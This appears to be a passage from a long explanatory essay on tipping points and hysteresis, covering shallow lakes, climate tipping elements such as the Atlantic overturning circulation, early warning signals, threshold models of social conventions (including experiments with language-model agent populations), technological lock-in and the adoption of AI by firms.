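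The most direct challenge to the standard example is a 2023 paper by Davidson, Sayer and Jeppesen, *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*. They used simulations and data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They compared nutrients with chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains, in single years and in averages over up to five years. The longer the period, the more closely chlorophyll followed nutrients, and they found no sign of two separate groups of lakes. In a conference abstract, they add sediment records from three lakes where decades of gradual change preceded the loss of plants.

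This is serious evidence against the idea that shallow lakes commonly have two long-lasting levels of algae. Averaging over five years should not hide states that persist for decades. But algae may be the wrong state variable. In Lake Veluwe, algae fell promptly after the phosphorus cut, but the plants did not return for another decade. A study of chlorophyll alone would have missed the delay. Paige and colleagues describe the dispute over lakes as unresolved, with some researchers still citing such delayed recoveries as evidence of two states.

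### Testing people and firms

Researchers can adapt some of these tests to people, and the test for divergence is probably the most practical. An employer could randomly assign some teams to start with heavy use of an AI tool and others to start with little, then give every team the same access at the same price. If the teams were using the tool about equally within months, their different starts would have had no lasting effect. If their use still differed, they might be in different stable states or just slow to change.

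A firm could also test for non-recovery by suspending a tool for a month, restoring it, and seeing whether use returns to its former level. Testing skills this way raises an ethical problem, since no hospital should let surgeons lose an ability just to find out whether it comes back. Researchers can instead give some staff extra practice and check whether their skill gains last while the tool remains available.

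Researchers can test for discontinuity over weeks or months, because vendors can raise and lower prices and employers can widen and restrict access. They can't run such a test over a whole career, and would have to wait for a price rise, a ban or a long outage. Unlike lakes, people also look ahead. Those who expect a ban to end soon may wait for it to pass, so a short trial can make their habits look harder to change than they are. Testing for random divergence requires many separate groups under the same conditions. This is practical with small groups online but hardly with a country's labour market or tax office, because there is only one of each.

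Connell and Sousa's requirement of a full turnover is harder to meet. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year at random, about a third of the original staff are still there after ten years. A practice that has lasted ten years may therefore persist partly because of their habits. In a profession, a full turnover takes about as long as a career.

The ecological tests suggest a checklist for claims that a social system, or one that involves AI, has tipped into a state it will not leave by itself:

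1. *A named state variable.* "Dependence on AI" is too vague. Unaided skill and the share of people using AI are both measurable, and one may recover while the other does not.
2. *A named driver that the system does not itself control.* Ecologists have trouble with this too. Harper, Carrier-Belleau and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in tipping points research across freshwater, marine, and terrestrial ecosystems*, include the best way to identify key drivers among their 18 priority questions.
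3. *A measured reinforcing feedback.* The measurement should cover the whole loop and establish that it outweighs the damping.
4. *An observed return path.* Somebody has to record the state after the driver has gone back to its earlier level. A rising adoption curve contains no such information, and neither do statistical warning signs that a system is recovering more slowly.
5. *A record much longer than the recovery time.* If people need two years to relearn a skill, six months without recovery is what one would expect from a system with a single resting state.
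6. *Rival explanations excluded.* The main ones are a second driver, a slow cycle, existing differences between the people or firms compared, and a steep response that would reverse at the same threshold.

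## Thresholds in the Earth system and early warning signals

Climate scientists look for thresholds using ice cores, sediments, recent measurements and computer models. In 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues used such evidence to list nine "tipping elements", large parts of the climate system that human activity could push past a threshold this century. The list included the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic overturning circulation.

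Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed the research since then and produced a new list of 16, nine of global importance and seven of regional importance. For each they estimated a threshold, in degrees of warming since pre-industrial times, and how long the change would take. Five of their estimates give an idea of the spread:

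| Element | Best estimate (°C) | Range (°C) | Duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 | 0.8–3.0 | 10,000 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 | 1.0–3.0 | 2,000 |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 | 1.0–2.0 | 10 |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 | 2.0–6.0 | 100 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 | 1.4–8.0 | 50 |

They had high confidence in the first three thresholds and low confidence in the last two.

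To qualify as a tipping point, a change must become self-perpetuating beyond a threshold and have large effects. Arctic summer sea ice was on the 2008 list but did not meet these criteria. Melting ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice, but other feedbacks release heat and weaken this effect. Summer ice has so far shrunk roughly in proportion to total emissions.

The definition does not require the change to be fast or irreversible. Armstrong McKay and colleagues allow for reversible tipping points as a special case, including in systems with only one stable state. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) likewise describes the reorganisation of a system past its threshold as "often" abrupt or irreversible, partly because models cannot easily prove irreversibility over very long periods. A system can therefore be on the list without evidence of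 hysteresis, but there is separate evidence of it for the Greenland ice sheet. As the ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Ice would spread over the whole island only if warming were below about 0.3 to 0.5°C, but an existing ice sheet can at least partly survive well above that.

In October 2025, *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025) announced that warm-water coral reefs were crossing their tipping point. Warming had reached about 1.4°C, and coral specialists now put the threshold at 1.2°C, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) acknowledge that warming had already passed 1.2°C by 2023, but explain that they had since become more certain that reefs would soon face 1.5°C. Between 2023 and 2025, the worst bleaching event on record had also exposed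 more than 80% of reefs to heat that can make corals expel the algae that feed them.

This is strong evidence of severe and growing damage, but weaker evidence of a second stable state. Not all reefs exposed to heat die, and reefs differ in how they respond. McField and colleagues want warming brought back below 1.2°C, and eventually to 1°C, to keep functioning reefs on a meaningful scale. They expect reefs to be lost in roughly the same range, so they have not identified a separate threshold for recovery. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025), Pep Canadell, who directs the Global Carbon Project, set aside the "controversy over what is and is not a tipping point" and stressed that the harm increases every year.

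### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The case for two stable states is more developed for the Atlantic circulation. Warm, salty surface water flows north, cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. Keating reports in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?* that instruments moored across the ocean at the latitude of Florida measured an average flow of 16.9 million cubic metres per second between 2004 and 2020.

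Rain, rivers and melting ice make the northern water fresher and lighter, so less of it sinks and the flow slows. This creates a reinforcing feedback, because a slower flow brings less salt from the tropics, which makes the northern water fresher still. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that such a system could have two stable rates of flow under the same conditions.

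Later researchers found the same behaviour in much more detailed models. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, reported the first such tipping event in a state-of-the-art global climate model. Van Westen and Dijkstra also applied the ecologists' test for discontinuity to the model. Over 4,400 simulated years, they slowly increased the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic and then slowly reduced it. The circulation recovered only when the inflow was about 0.4 million cubic metres per second lower than at the collapse.

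That gap is far larger than the flow of fresh water from Greenland. *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025) cites an ice loss of about 196 cubic kilometres a year between 2010 and 2022, or around 0.006 million cubic metres per second. Experiments that add fresh water may also represent the wrong cause. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that a warmer atmosphere, which stops the ocean from losing heat, is perhaps more likely than fresh water to start a change. It calls for modellers to look for two stable states by raising carbon dioxide rather than adding fresh water.

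### Why recovery slows near a fold

In the real ocean, some researchers look for signs of an approaching fold in the circulation's ordinary fluctuations. The cubic model, dx/dt = a + kx − x³, shows why there might be any. If something nudges x slightly away from a stable state, the displacement shrinks at the rate

r = 3x² − k

where x is the resting state. With k = 1, r is 2 at the lower resting state when a = 0, and it falls to zero at the fold, where x = −0.58.

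Random pushes continually disturb a real system. If the system recovers slowly, the effects of these pushes accumulate and its state x wanders further, so the variance of x rises. Successive readings also become more alike, so the correlation between them, called *autocorrelation*, rises. For small random pushes of constant strength s and a recovery rate r, the variance is s²/(2r), and the correlation between readings a time t apart is e^(−rt).

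| Driver a | Resting state x | Recovery rate r | Variance, compared with a = 0 | Correlation of readings one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Most of the fall in the recovery rate comes late in the approach to the fold. At a = 0.2, the driver is just over halfway there, but the rate has fallen by only a third.

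To look for early warning signals in data, researchers take a long series of readings, subtract the slow trend, and calculate the variance and autocorrelation within a window that slides along the record. If both rise, the system may be recovering more slowly from disturbances.

Slower recovery does not prove that a fold is ahead, though. Suppose k is −0.2, so that the system has only one stable state and a steep but reversible response. As x rises from −1 to 0, the recovery rate drops from 3.2 to 0.2 and the variance grows sixteenfold. Once x passes zero, recovery speeds up again, and the system does not jump to another state.

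Early warning signals have appeared in experiments where researchers controlled the driver and measured the system often. In the yeast experiment by Dai and co-workers, populations diluted more heavily each day were closer to collapse, and their density fluctuated more widely and more slowly. Annelies Veraart and colleagues (2012) grew cyanobacteria, which shade one another from harmful light. They raised the light in steps and repeatedly removed some of the cells, and the cultures recovered more slowly as they approached collapse. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added largemouth bass to a lake full of smaller fish and compared it with a lake they left alone. They detected warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

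### The forecast for the Atlantic

Direct, continuous measurements of the Atlantic circulation began only in 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, therefore used sea surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in, since a weaker flow should carry less heat there. The variance and autocorrelation of these temperatures had both risen. They assumed that the circulation was moving steadily towards a fold, fitted an equation for a system near one, and calculated when the circulation would reach it. They estimated a date around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

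The range covers statistical uncertainty if the assumptions hold, but the fit cannot establish that a fold exists or that the driver will keep changing at the same rate. The temperature data are also a weakness, because ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and both the growing coverage and the methods for filling gaps can change the variance. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation with other datasets and other proxies for the circulation, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. Even in a simulation that ended in collapse, van Westen and colleagues found that the usual warning signals depended on which years they analysed. They suggest instead monitoring the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, which is a physical quantity.

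*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports that recovery from disturbances is slowing in the eastern part of the far North Atlantic, in both observations and climate models. The models matched the observations only when they warmed beyond the Paris Agreement goal, which suggests that they make the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) too stable. The IPCC has the same concern about models, although it still considers a collapse before 2100 unlikely.

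The newest assessment comes from a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts, which MacGilchrist and colleagues summarised in September. Participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms. They also agreed that warning signals based on slowing recovery are "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application", partly because of false alarms. They disagreed about whether the circulation has already weakened since about 1850 and whether realistic warming could tip it. They considered two stable states plausible, but found the evidence for total collapses in the distant past less robust than scientists once thought. A 2026 review that Keating cites concludes more confidently that today's circulation has two stable states.

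The moored instruments have recorded a decline in the circulation of roughly 1 million cubic metres per second per decade. Wind causes much of the variation, and Keating cites an estimate that researchers will need data until at least 2033 to separate out the effect of human-caused warming. A prediction that the circulation will weaken is therefore much safer than any predicted date for its collapse.

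### False alarms and missed shifts

Researchers have often tested warning signals on historical records that ended in a collapse. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 why this is misleading. They simulated systems under constant conditions, where random pushes occasionally caused a collapse, and examined only the runs that had collapsed. These runs showed warning signals unusually often, even though no fold was approaching. A system crosses the boundary by chance only after a series of pushes in the same direction, and such a series can look like slowing recovery. A fair test must also include records that did not end in collapse, as experiments with several copies of a system do.

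False alarms matter more when few systems are in danger. Suppose that 5 systems out of 100 are approaching a fold, and that a test detects 80% of them but also gives a false alarm for 20% of the others. It will raise 23 alarms, of which 4 will be correct and 19 false.

Early warning signals can also miss a real shift. If random pushes tip a system while the driver stays constant, its recovery rate need not fall beforehand. If the driver suddenly accelerates, there may be too little time for a trend to appear. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025) note in *Earth System tipping points and risks* that the Atlantic circulation seems sensitive to the speed of warming. In Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points*, the climate scientist Gerrit Lohmann says that random variation can make a system tip earlier or later, and prefers to speak of "critical ranges".

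Variance and autocorrelation can also rise when a system's recovery has not slowed. Stronger storms raise the variance, and better instruments can raise the autocorrelation by reducing the random measurement errors that make successive readings less alike.

### What the method would need in a social system

To apply these signals to a workplace or a labour market, researchers would need a long, regular series of measurements from a system that fluctuates around a resting state. AI use has been growing quickly, so the trend dominates any fluctuations around it. The tools also keep changing, so a survey question about "using AI" may measure something different each year.

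The amount of data required is also a serious obstacle. Suppose a working habit follows the cubic, and a small disturbance to it shrinks to about a seventh of its size in a month. When the driver is halfway to the fold, the correlation between consecutive monthly readings has risen from about 0.14 to 0.27. To distinguish them reliably, researchers would need more than 400 readings from each of two periods, or over 30 years of monthly data per period. Continuous measurement would reduce this to roughly five years per period, but ChatGPT has been available only since late 2022. Monthly unemployment figures go back much further in some countries, but governments have changed their policies many times in those decades, and recessions are large, infrequent disturbances.

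It would be more practical to measure recovery directly, as Veraart and colleagues did after removing cells from their cultures. An employer could record how quickly people return to their usual way of working after each short outage of an AI tool. If recovery from similar outages took longer each time, the employer would have a reason to look for a threshold, but would still have to rule out a change in the tool, the staff or the work as the cause.

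## How people copying one another can tip a group

In a clear lake, each plant makes the water a little better for other plants. People can affect one another in a similar way when they decide what to do by watching how many others are already doing it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modelled this for choices with two options, such as whether to join a riot, go on strike or walk out of a dull lecture. He gave each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will.

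Suppose 100 people in a square will each riot once enough others have, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still gets broken, but nobody else joins. The two crowds are almost identical, so Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

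Chance also affects how many people riot. If crowds of 100 gather at random in a large city where all these thresholds are equally common, about 37% of the crowds contain nobody with threshold 0. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although the mix of thresholds in the city stays the same.

### Two stable levels of participation

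A crowd with evenly spread thresholds is fragile because each new rioter brings in exactly one more. Thresholds that cluster around an average give a different result. If r(t) is the share of people acting at one moment, the share acting at the next is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. With clustered thresholds, F is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, because few people have very low thresholds, then steeply near the average, and then levels off. Participation comes to rest wherever F(r) = r. An S-shaped curve can meet this condition at a low stable level, a high stable level and an unstable level in between.

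Granovetter tried this with 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. He kept the average fixed and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters increased gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, at a fold, the number jumped to nearly 100. With a standard deviation of 10, the crowd can settle with either about one person or practically everyone rioting, and the boundary between the two basins is at about 14 rioters.

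As in the cubic equation, there can be two stable levels only if the feedback is strong enough. At some level of participation, one extra participant must lead more than one other person to join. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve, its standard deviation must be below about 40 for this to happen.

### What happens when the instigators leave

A few people who act regardless of what others do can start a cascade. The cascade would be evidence of hysteresis only if the new behaviour survived after those people left, and the threshold model can produce cascades whether or not it does.

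Suppose the thresholds of 100 people have a standard deviation of 35, and people stop acting when participation falls below their threshold. Ten outsiders join, act constantly for a while, and then leave. The table shows how many of the original 100 are acting at each stage.

| Average threshold | Before the outsiders arrive | While they are present | After they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 | 94 | 82 |
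| 55 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

With an average threshold of 50, the group has two stable levels of participation, and the outsiders move it from the lower to the higher. If the average is 55, the low level is the only stable one, and participation stays high only while the outsiders are present. The two groups look much the same until the outsiders leave, so researchers can't distinguish them with an experiment that ends before then.

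### Neighbourhoods

*Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (Bramson, 2008) traces the term "tipping point" to Morton Grodzins, who used it in 1957 for the share of non-white residents at which white residents began to leave a neighbourhood in large numbers. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled how this could happen. Suppose each white family will stay only while the minority share of the neighbourhood is below its own limit. When the least tolerant family leaves and a minority family moves in, the share rises, perhaps past the next family's limit. The departures can continue until no white families are left, even though most would have stayed had the minority share not changed.

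Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, model a version of this in the housing market. As more minority families want to live in a neighbourhood, its minority share at first rises gradually and the mix remains stable. When minority demand reaches a fold, the stable mix disappears, and white families leave until none remain. If minority demand later falls back, the neighbourhood typically doesn't return to its earlier mix, so the model has hysteresis.

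Card and colleagues tested for tipping in US census data from 1970 to 2000. For each decade, they used between 35,000 and 41,000 census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people each, from more than 100 metropolitan areas. They did not know in advance where each city's tipping point would be, and a search for the biggest jump will find one even in random data. They therefore used two-thirds of the tracts to locate each city's most likely tipping point and the remaining third to test whether there was a jump there.

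The average tipping point was a minority share of between 9% and 14%, depending on the decade and the method used to find it. Growth in the white population dropped sharply above that share. The drop, by the preferred method, was 12% of a tract's initial population in the 1970s, 14% in the 1980s and 7% in the 1990s. Tipping points were higher in cities where white residents expressed more tolerant views in surveys. Not every city fitted the pattern. The change in Pittsburgh in the 1980s, for example, was smooth.

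William Easterly studied the same data in 2005 and concluded that neighbourhoods' racial shares change smoothly. Card and colleagues count a steep slope as tipping, as well as a jump, because neighbourhoods in one city may tip at slightly different points. This is reasonable, but it makes a true jump hard to distinguish from a steep, reversible response. Minority populations were growing in most of these cities, so the data mainly cover one direction of change and do not test the prediction that a neighbourhood stays tipped after demand falls.

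In a follow-up using census data, Card and colleagues found that neighbourhoods below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents, so some mixed neighbourhoods may last. This is a problem for Schelling's model, in which, they explain, any mixed neighbourhood is unstable and a few extra families of either group can start a chain of departures by the other.

### Overturning a convention

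An experiment can show what would have happened with a slightly smaller push, which census data cannot. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. The members of each group met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a person in a photograph. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partners' answers, yet every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates in each group then all began entering a different name.

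In five groups, confederates made up 15% to 21% of the group, and by the end only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the other participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure is not universal. They reproduced it with a model in which people use whichever name they have met most often in their last 12 interactions. In a large population, this model gives a critical share of 24.2%. The critical share rises to 40% if people remember 100 interactions, and falls below 10% if they value a match on the new name twice as highly as one on the old name. It also drops slightly if each person meets only a few others.

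The confederates kept entering the new name until the game ended, according to Centola and colleagues' supplementary material. The experiment is good evidence that a minority can start a cascade, but it did not test whether the new name would survive without the confederates. It would probably have survived in groups where everyone had switched, because the pay-offs reward whichever name is common and the groups had kept their first name without much help.

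A norm can also outlast people's support for it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports experiments in which participants' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm. Each participant had to weigh the benefit of breaking with the norm against the penalty for differing from the others. In 96% of the experimental societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and norms that had become harmful persisted. The first to break with the norm tended to dislike conformity more and be more willing to take risks.

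In a column about this work, Andreoni and colleagues mention hysteresis as a reason a norm may not reflect what a society now wants. A delayed change in the norm is consistent with hysteresis, but confirming hysteresis would also require moving preferences back.

### Populations of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) later ran the naming game with language models in place of people, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Each population had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. Each agent chose from ten letters after reading a record of its last five interactions. The instructions offered a reward for matching a partner and did not mention a wider group. Populations of all four models tested nevertheless agreed on a single letter, and three of the four did so within about 15 rounds.

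The populations favoured some letters over others, even when individual agents with no history had no significant preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the favoured option in a pair the strong convention and the other the weak one. They then started populations in full agreement on one option and added committed agents that always used the other. It took more committed agents to overturn a strong convention than a weak one.

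The critical share of committed agents ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, or one agent in its population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in between. Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned their weak convention without any committed agents, so agreement on that letter was not a stable state.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), Bin Tareaf reported similar tests on smaller models that anyone can download. The committed share ranged from 10% to 40%.

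| Model | Smallest tested share that overturned the convention in at least half of runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B | None |
| Qwen1.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | No convention formed |

None of these models matched the human range of 21% to 25%, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to tip.

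Agents running the same model may agree without copying one another. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might be reproducing naming experiments they had read about in training. Bin Tareaf found that in five models the agents agreed from their first interactions, always on the first name in the list. When each agent received the names in a different order, these populations took between 75 and 129 interactions to reach a convention, instead of 50, but still settled on the same name. The agents seem to negotiate, but they also share a preference for certain names, which is a good reason not to use their critical shares as estimates for people.

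The critical share also depends on who interacts with whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents using response probabilities from four language models. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions. The models in these 2026 studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

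Unlike these experiments with language models, *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a new convention survives after the committed agents leave. It used simulations based on the responses of four models. Once a change had enough momentum, the population could often complete the switch even if the committed agents left. If they left too early, the change could fail, and sometimes the population settled on a third option that nobody had promoted.

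Flint and colleagues also found that a switch can be much harder to reverse than to make. One population of DeepSeek agents switched from one convention to another when 3% of the agents were committed to the new one, but switching back took a committed share of more than 63%. If the committed share is the driver, this is hysteresis in the strict sense, because the new convention remains when that share falls back to zero.

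The design of the game makes this result less surprising. Each agent could see only its last three interactions. Once all three involved the new convention, the agent had no record of the old one, and a population of such agents was in the same state as one that had chosen the new convention from the start. People remember an abandoned habit for much longer and may go back to it. Repeating Centola and colleagues' experiment with the confederates removed halfway through would be an inexpensive way to find out whether they do.

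## Technological lock-in and the adoption of AI

People often adopt a name or a norm because others use it. They may adopt a technology for the same reason. A telephone, for example, is more useful when more people own one. Wider use can also make a technology better or cheaper, because its makers gain experience and spread their costs over more customers. Economists call these effects *increasing returns* to adoption.

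### How early chance can pick the winner

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a contest between two new technologies, A and B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each keeps whichever technology they choose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. In Puffert's numerical version, in *Path Dependence*, the first adopter gets a value of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, and each technology gains 1 in value for every ten people who have adopted it.

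At first, everyone follows their own preference and the lead changes by chance. If 80 people have adopted A and 59 have adopted B, the next person who prefers B would get 10 + 5.9 = 15.9 from B but 8 + 8 = 16 from A, so they choose A. Everyone after them also chooses A, so A's lead keeps growing. Any lead of more than 20 locks in the winner. It takes 441 adopters on average to build such a lead, and each technology is equally likely to win. If A started with ten extra adopters, its chance of winning would be about 74%.

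Lock-in quickly becomes expensive to undo. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of just over 0.1 per adopter will bring people who prefer B back to it. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 8. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur warns that a subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology may cause it to drive out the winner. He adds that the two can share the market if both stop improving.

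The winner may be the worse technology. Suppose A is worth 10 to everyone at the start and B is worth 4, but A's value rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it and B's rises by 3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after them. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31. Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology, which is not true of most AI models. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a company that owned B could sell it at a loss to early adopters and raise the price later. Puffert replies that a company would do this only if it could foresee that B would turn out better.

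In this model, nobody gives up a technology, and no driver rises and then falls, so it demonstrates path dependence and lock-in but not hysteresis.

### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop the type bars jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming. But when touch typing arrived late in that decade, instructors taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Other manufacturers then switched to QWERTY, because they could change their keys cheaply and typists could not easily change their habits.

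David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in 1932. According to the Navy, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They tracked down the Navy report and described its flaws in a 1996 article for Reason, *Typing Errors*. In the Navy's experiment, reportedly run by Dvorak himself, 14 typists retrained on his keyboard became 75% faster, while 18 typists given more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests raised the QWERTY group's starting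 figure, which alone cut its measured gain by almost half.

The rebuttal established that the Navy study is unreliable and that retraining typists would probably not pay. Puffert accepts both points, but he cites an estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put the difference at 2% to 6%. The dispute did not settle why QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that makers of rival machines could have offered their own typing courses, but they had no evidence that many did. QWERTY may well have won because of an early accident, but it is a poor example of an expensive mistake.

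Markets may rarely lock in an inferior technology. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of a market staying with an inferior product. Puffert's best counterexample is the small coal wagon, which British railways kept using until after the Second World War. By one estimate, larger wagons and the equipment to handle them would have cut the railways' operating costs by 56%. But the collieries owned many of the small wagons, and a railway would have saved little until most of those wagons had gone. They disappeared soon after the government nationalised the collieries and the railways, which ended the divided ownership that had caused the lock-in.

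### Why firms start and stop at different prices

A firm can also become locked in without influence from other firms. A cost is *sunk* if the firm can't get the money back after changing its mind. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit modelled how sunk costs lead firms to enter a market at one price and leave it at another. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observes that firms wait until prices are well above their costs before investing, then endure long periods of losses before closing.

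The same reasoning applies to a firm considering an AI tool, except that here a low price encourages the firm to buy. Suppose the tool would save the firm $10,000 of work a month. Setting it up costs $60,000, and going back to the old way of working would cost $36,000. The firm plans 24 months ahead and expects today's price to last.

Suppose an AI tool saves a firm $10,000 a month before subtracting the tool's price. The firm adopts the tool if 24 months of net savings would exceed the $60,000 sunk cost of adopting it, which requires a price below $7,500 a month. It gives the tool up only if 24 months of net losses would exceed the $36,000 sunk cost of abandoning it, which requires a price above $11,500. At any price in between, the firm keeps doing whatever it did before. If the price drops from $9,000 to $7,000 and later returns to $9,000, the firm adopts the tool and keeps it. Without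 the two sunk costs, it would start and stop using the tool at $10,000.

The decision also depends on how long the firm expects the lower price to last. If the firm knew it would last only six months, it would expect to save just $36,000 over the 24 months and would not adopt the tool.

Uncertainty widens the gap. Suppose the price is $7,000 now but will move next month to either $5,000 or $9,000, with equal probability, and stay there. If the firm adopts now, its expected gain after paying for the set-up is $12,000. If it waits a month, it can adopt at $5,000 and gain $55,000, or stay out at $9,000 and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $27,500 on average, so the firm waits even though the price is below $7,500. A firm that already uses the tool has a similar reason to accept a high price for a while, because the price may fall again.

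*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs grow, and that established firms are more likely to leave when shocks last longer. Sunk investments also wear out, because once the software becomes obsolete and the trained staff leave, the firm has to pay for the set-up again, which it would not do at $9,000 a month. A technology can outlast its original equipment if its parts have to fit together. British railways replaced their early track and carriages long ago, but never all at once, so each new part had to match the old gauge.

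In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma that follows from switching costs. While a technology is new and easy to change, people cannot foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive. This dilemma is a reason to keep a technology easy to abandon while its harms are still uncertain.

### What could lock in the use of AI

Firms that adopt AI sink money into reorganising work, preparing data and training staff. They may also sign contracts that commit them to payments for a fixed term. Abandoning AI becomes even more expensive if employees lose the skill to work without it, or if a public body loses its experienced officials.

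Switching from one AI model to another is often much cheaper than giving up AI. Many business programs send text to a model and receive text back, so a developer can redirect them to a competitor's model, though someone still has to test the results and adjust the instructions. A firm may therefore be able to leave any one supplier but unable to give up AI. Conversely, a long contract may tie a firm to one supplier's tool that its staff hardly use. Competition between suppliers protects customers from lock-in to a single company, but it also makes AI cheaper and better, which encourages firms to build more of their work around it.

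A finished data centre is a sunk cost, so if demand for AI fell, its owner would keep it running as long as customers paid more than its running costs. Prices could then drop far enough to keep people using AI even after investors had lost money, but only until the chips needed replacing.

Other feedbacks work against adoption. Arthur points out that a popular technology can drive up the price of its inputs, as hydroelectric power does when the best sites for dams run out. Demand for AI can likewise raise the price of chips and electricity. Some benefits also shrink as more people adopt AI. A cover letter polished with AI helps an applicant less when all the other applicants have one, and employers then have more letters to read.

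### How many firms and people use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI. Between 17% and 20% said they had in the surveys from December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). By early October 2026, the share in the same survey had reached 24.6% (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7% over six surveys (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

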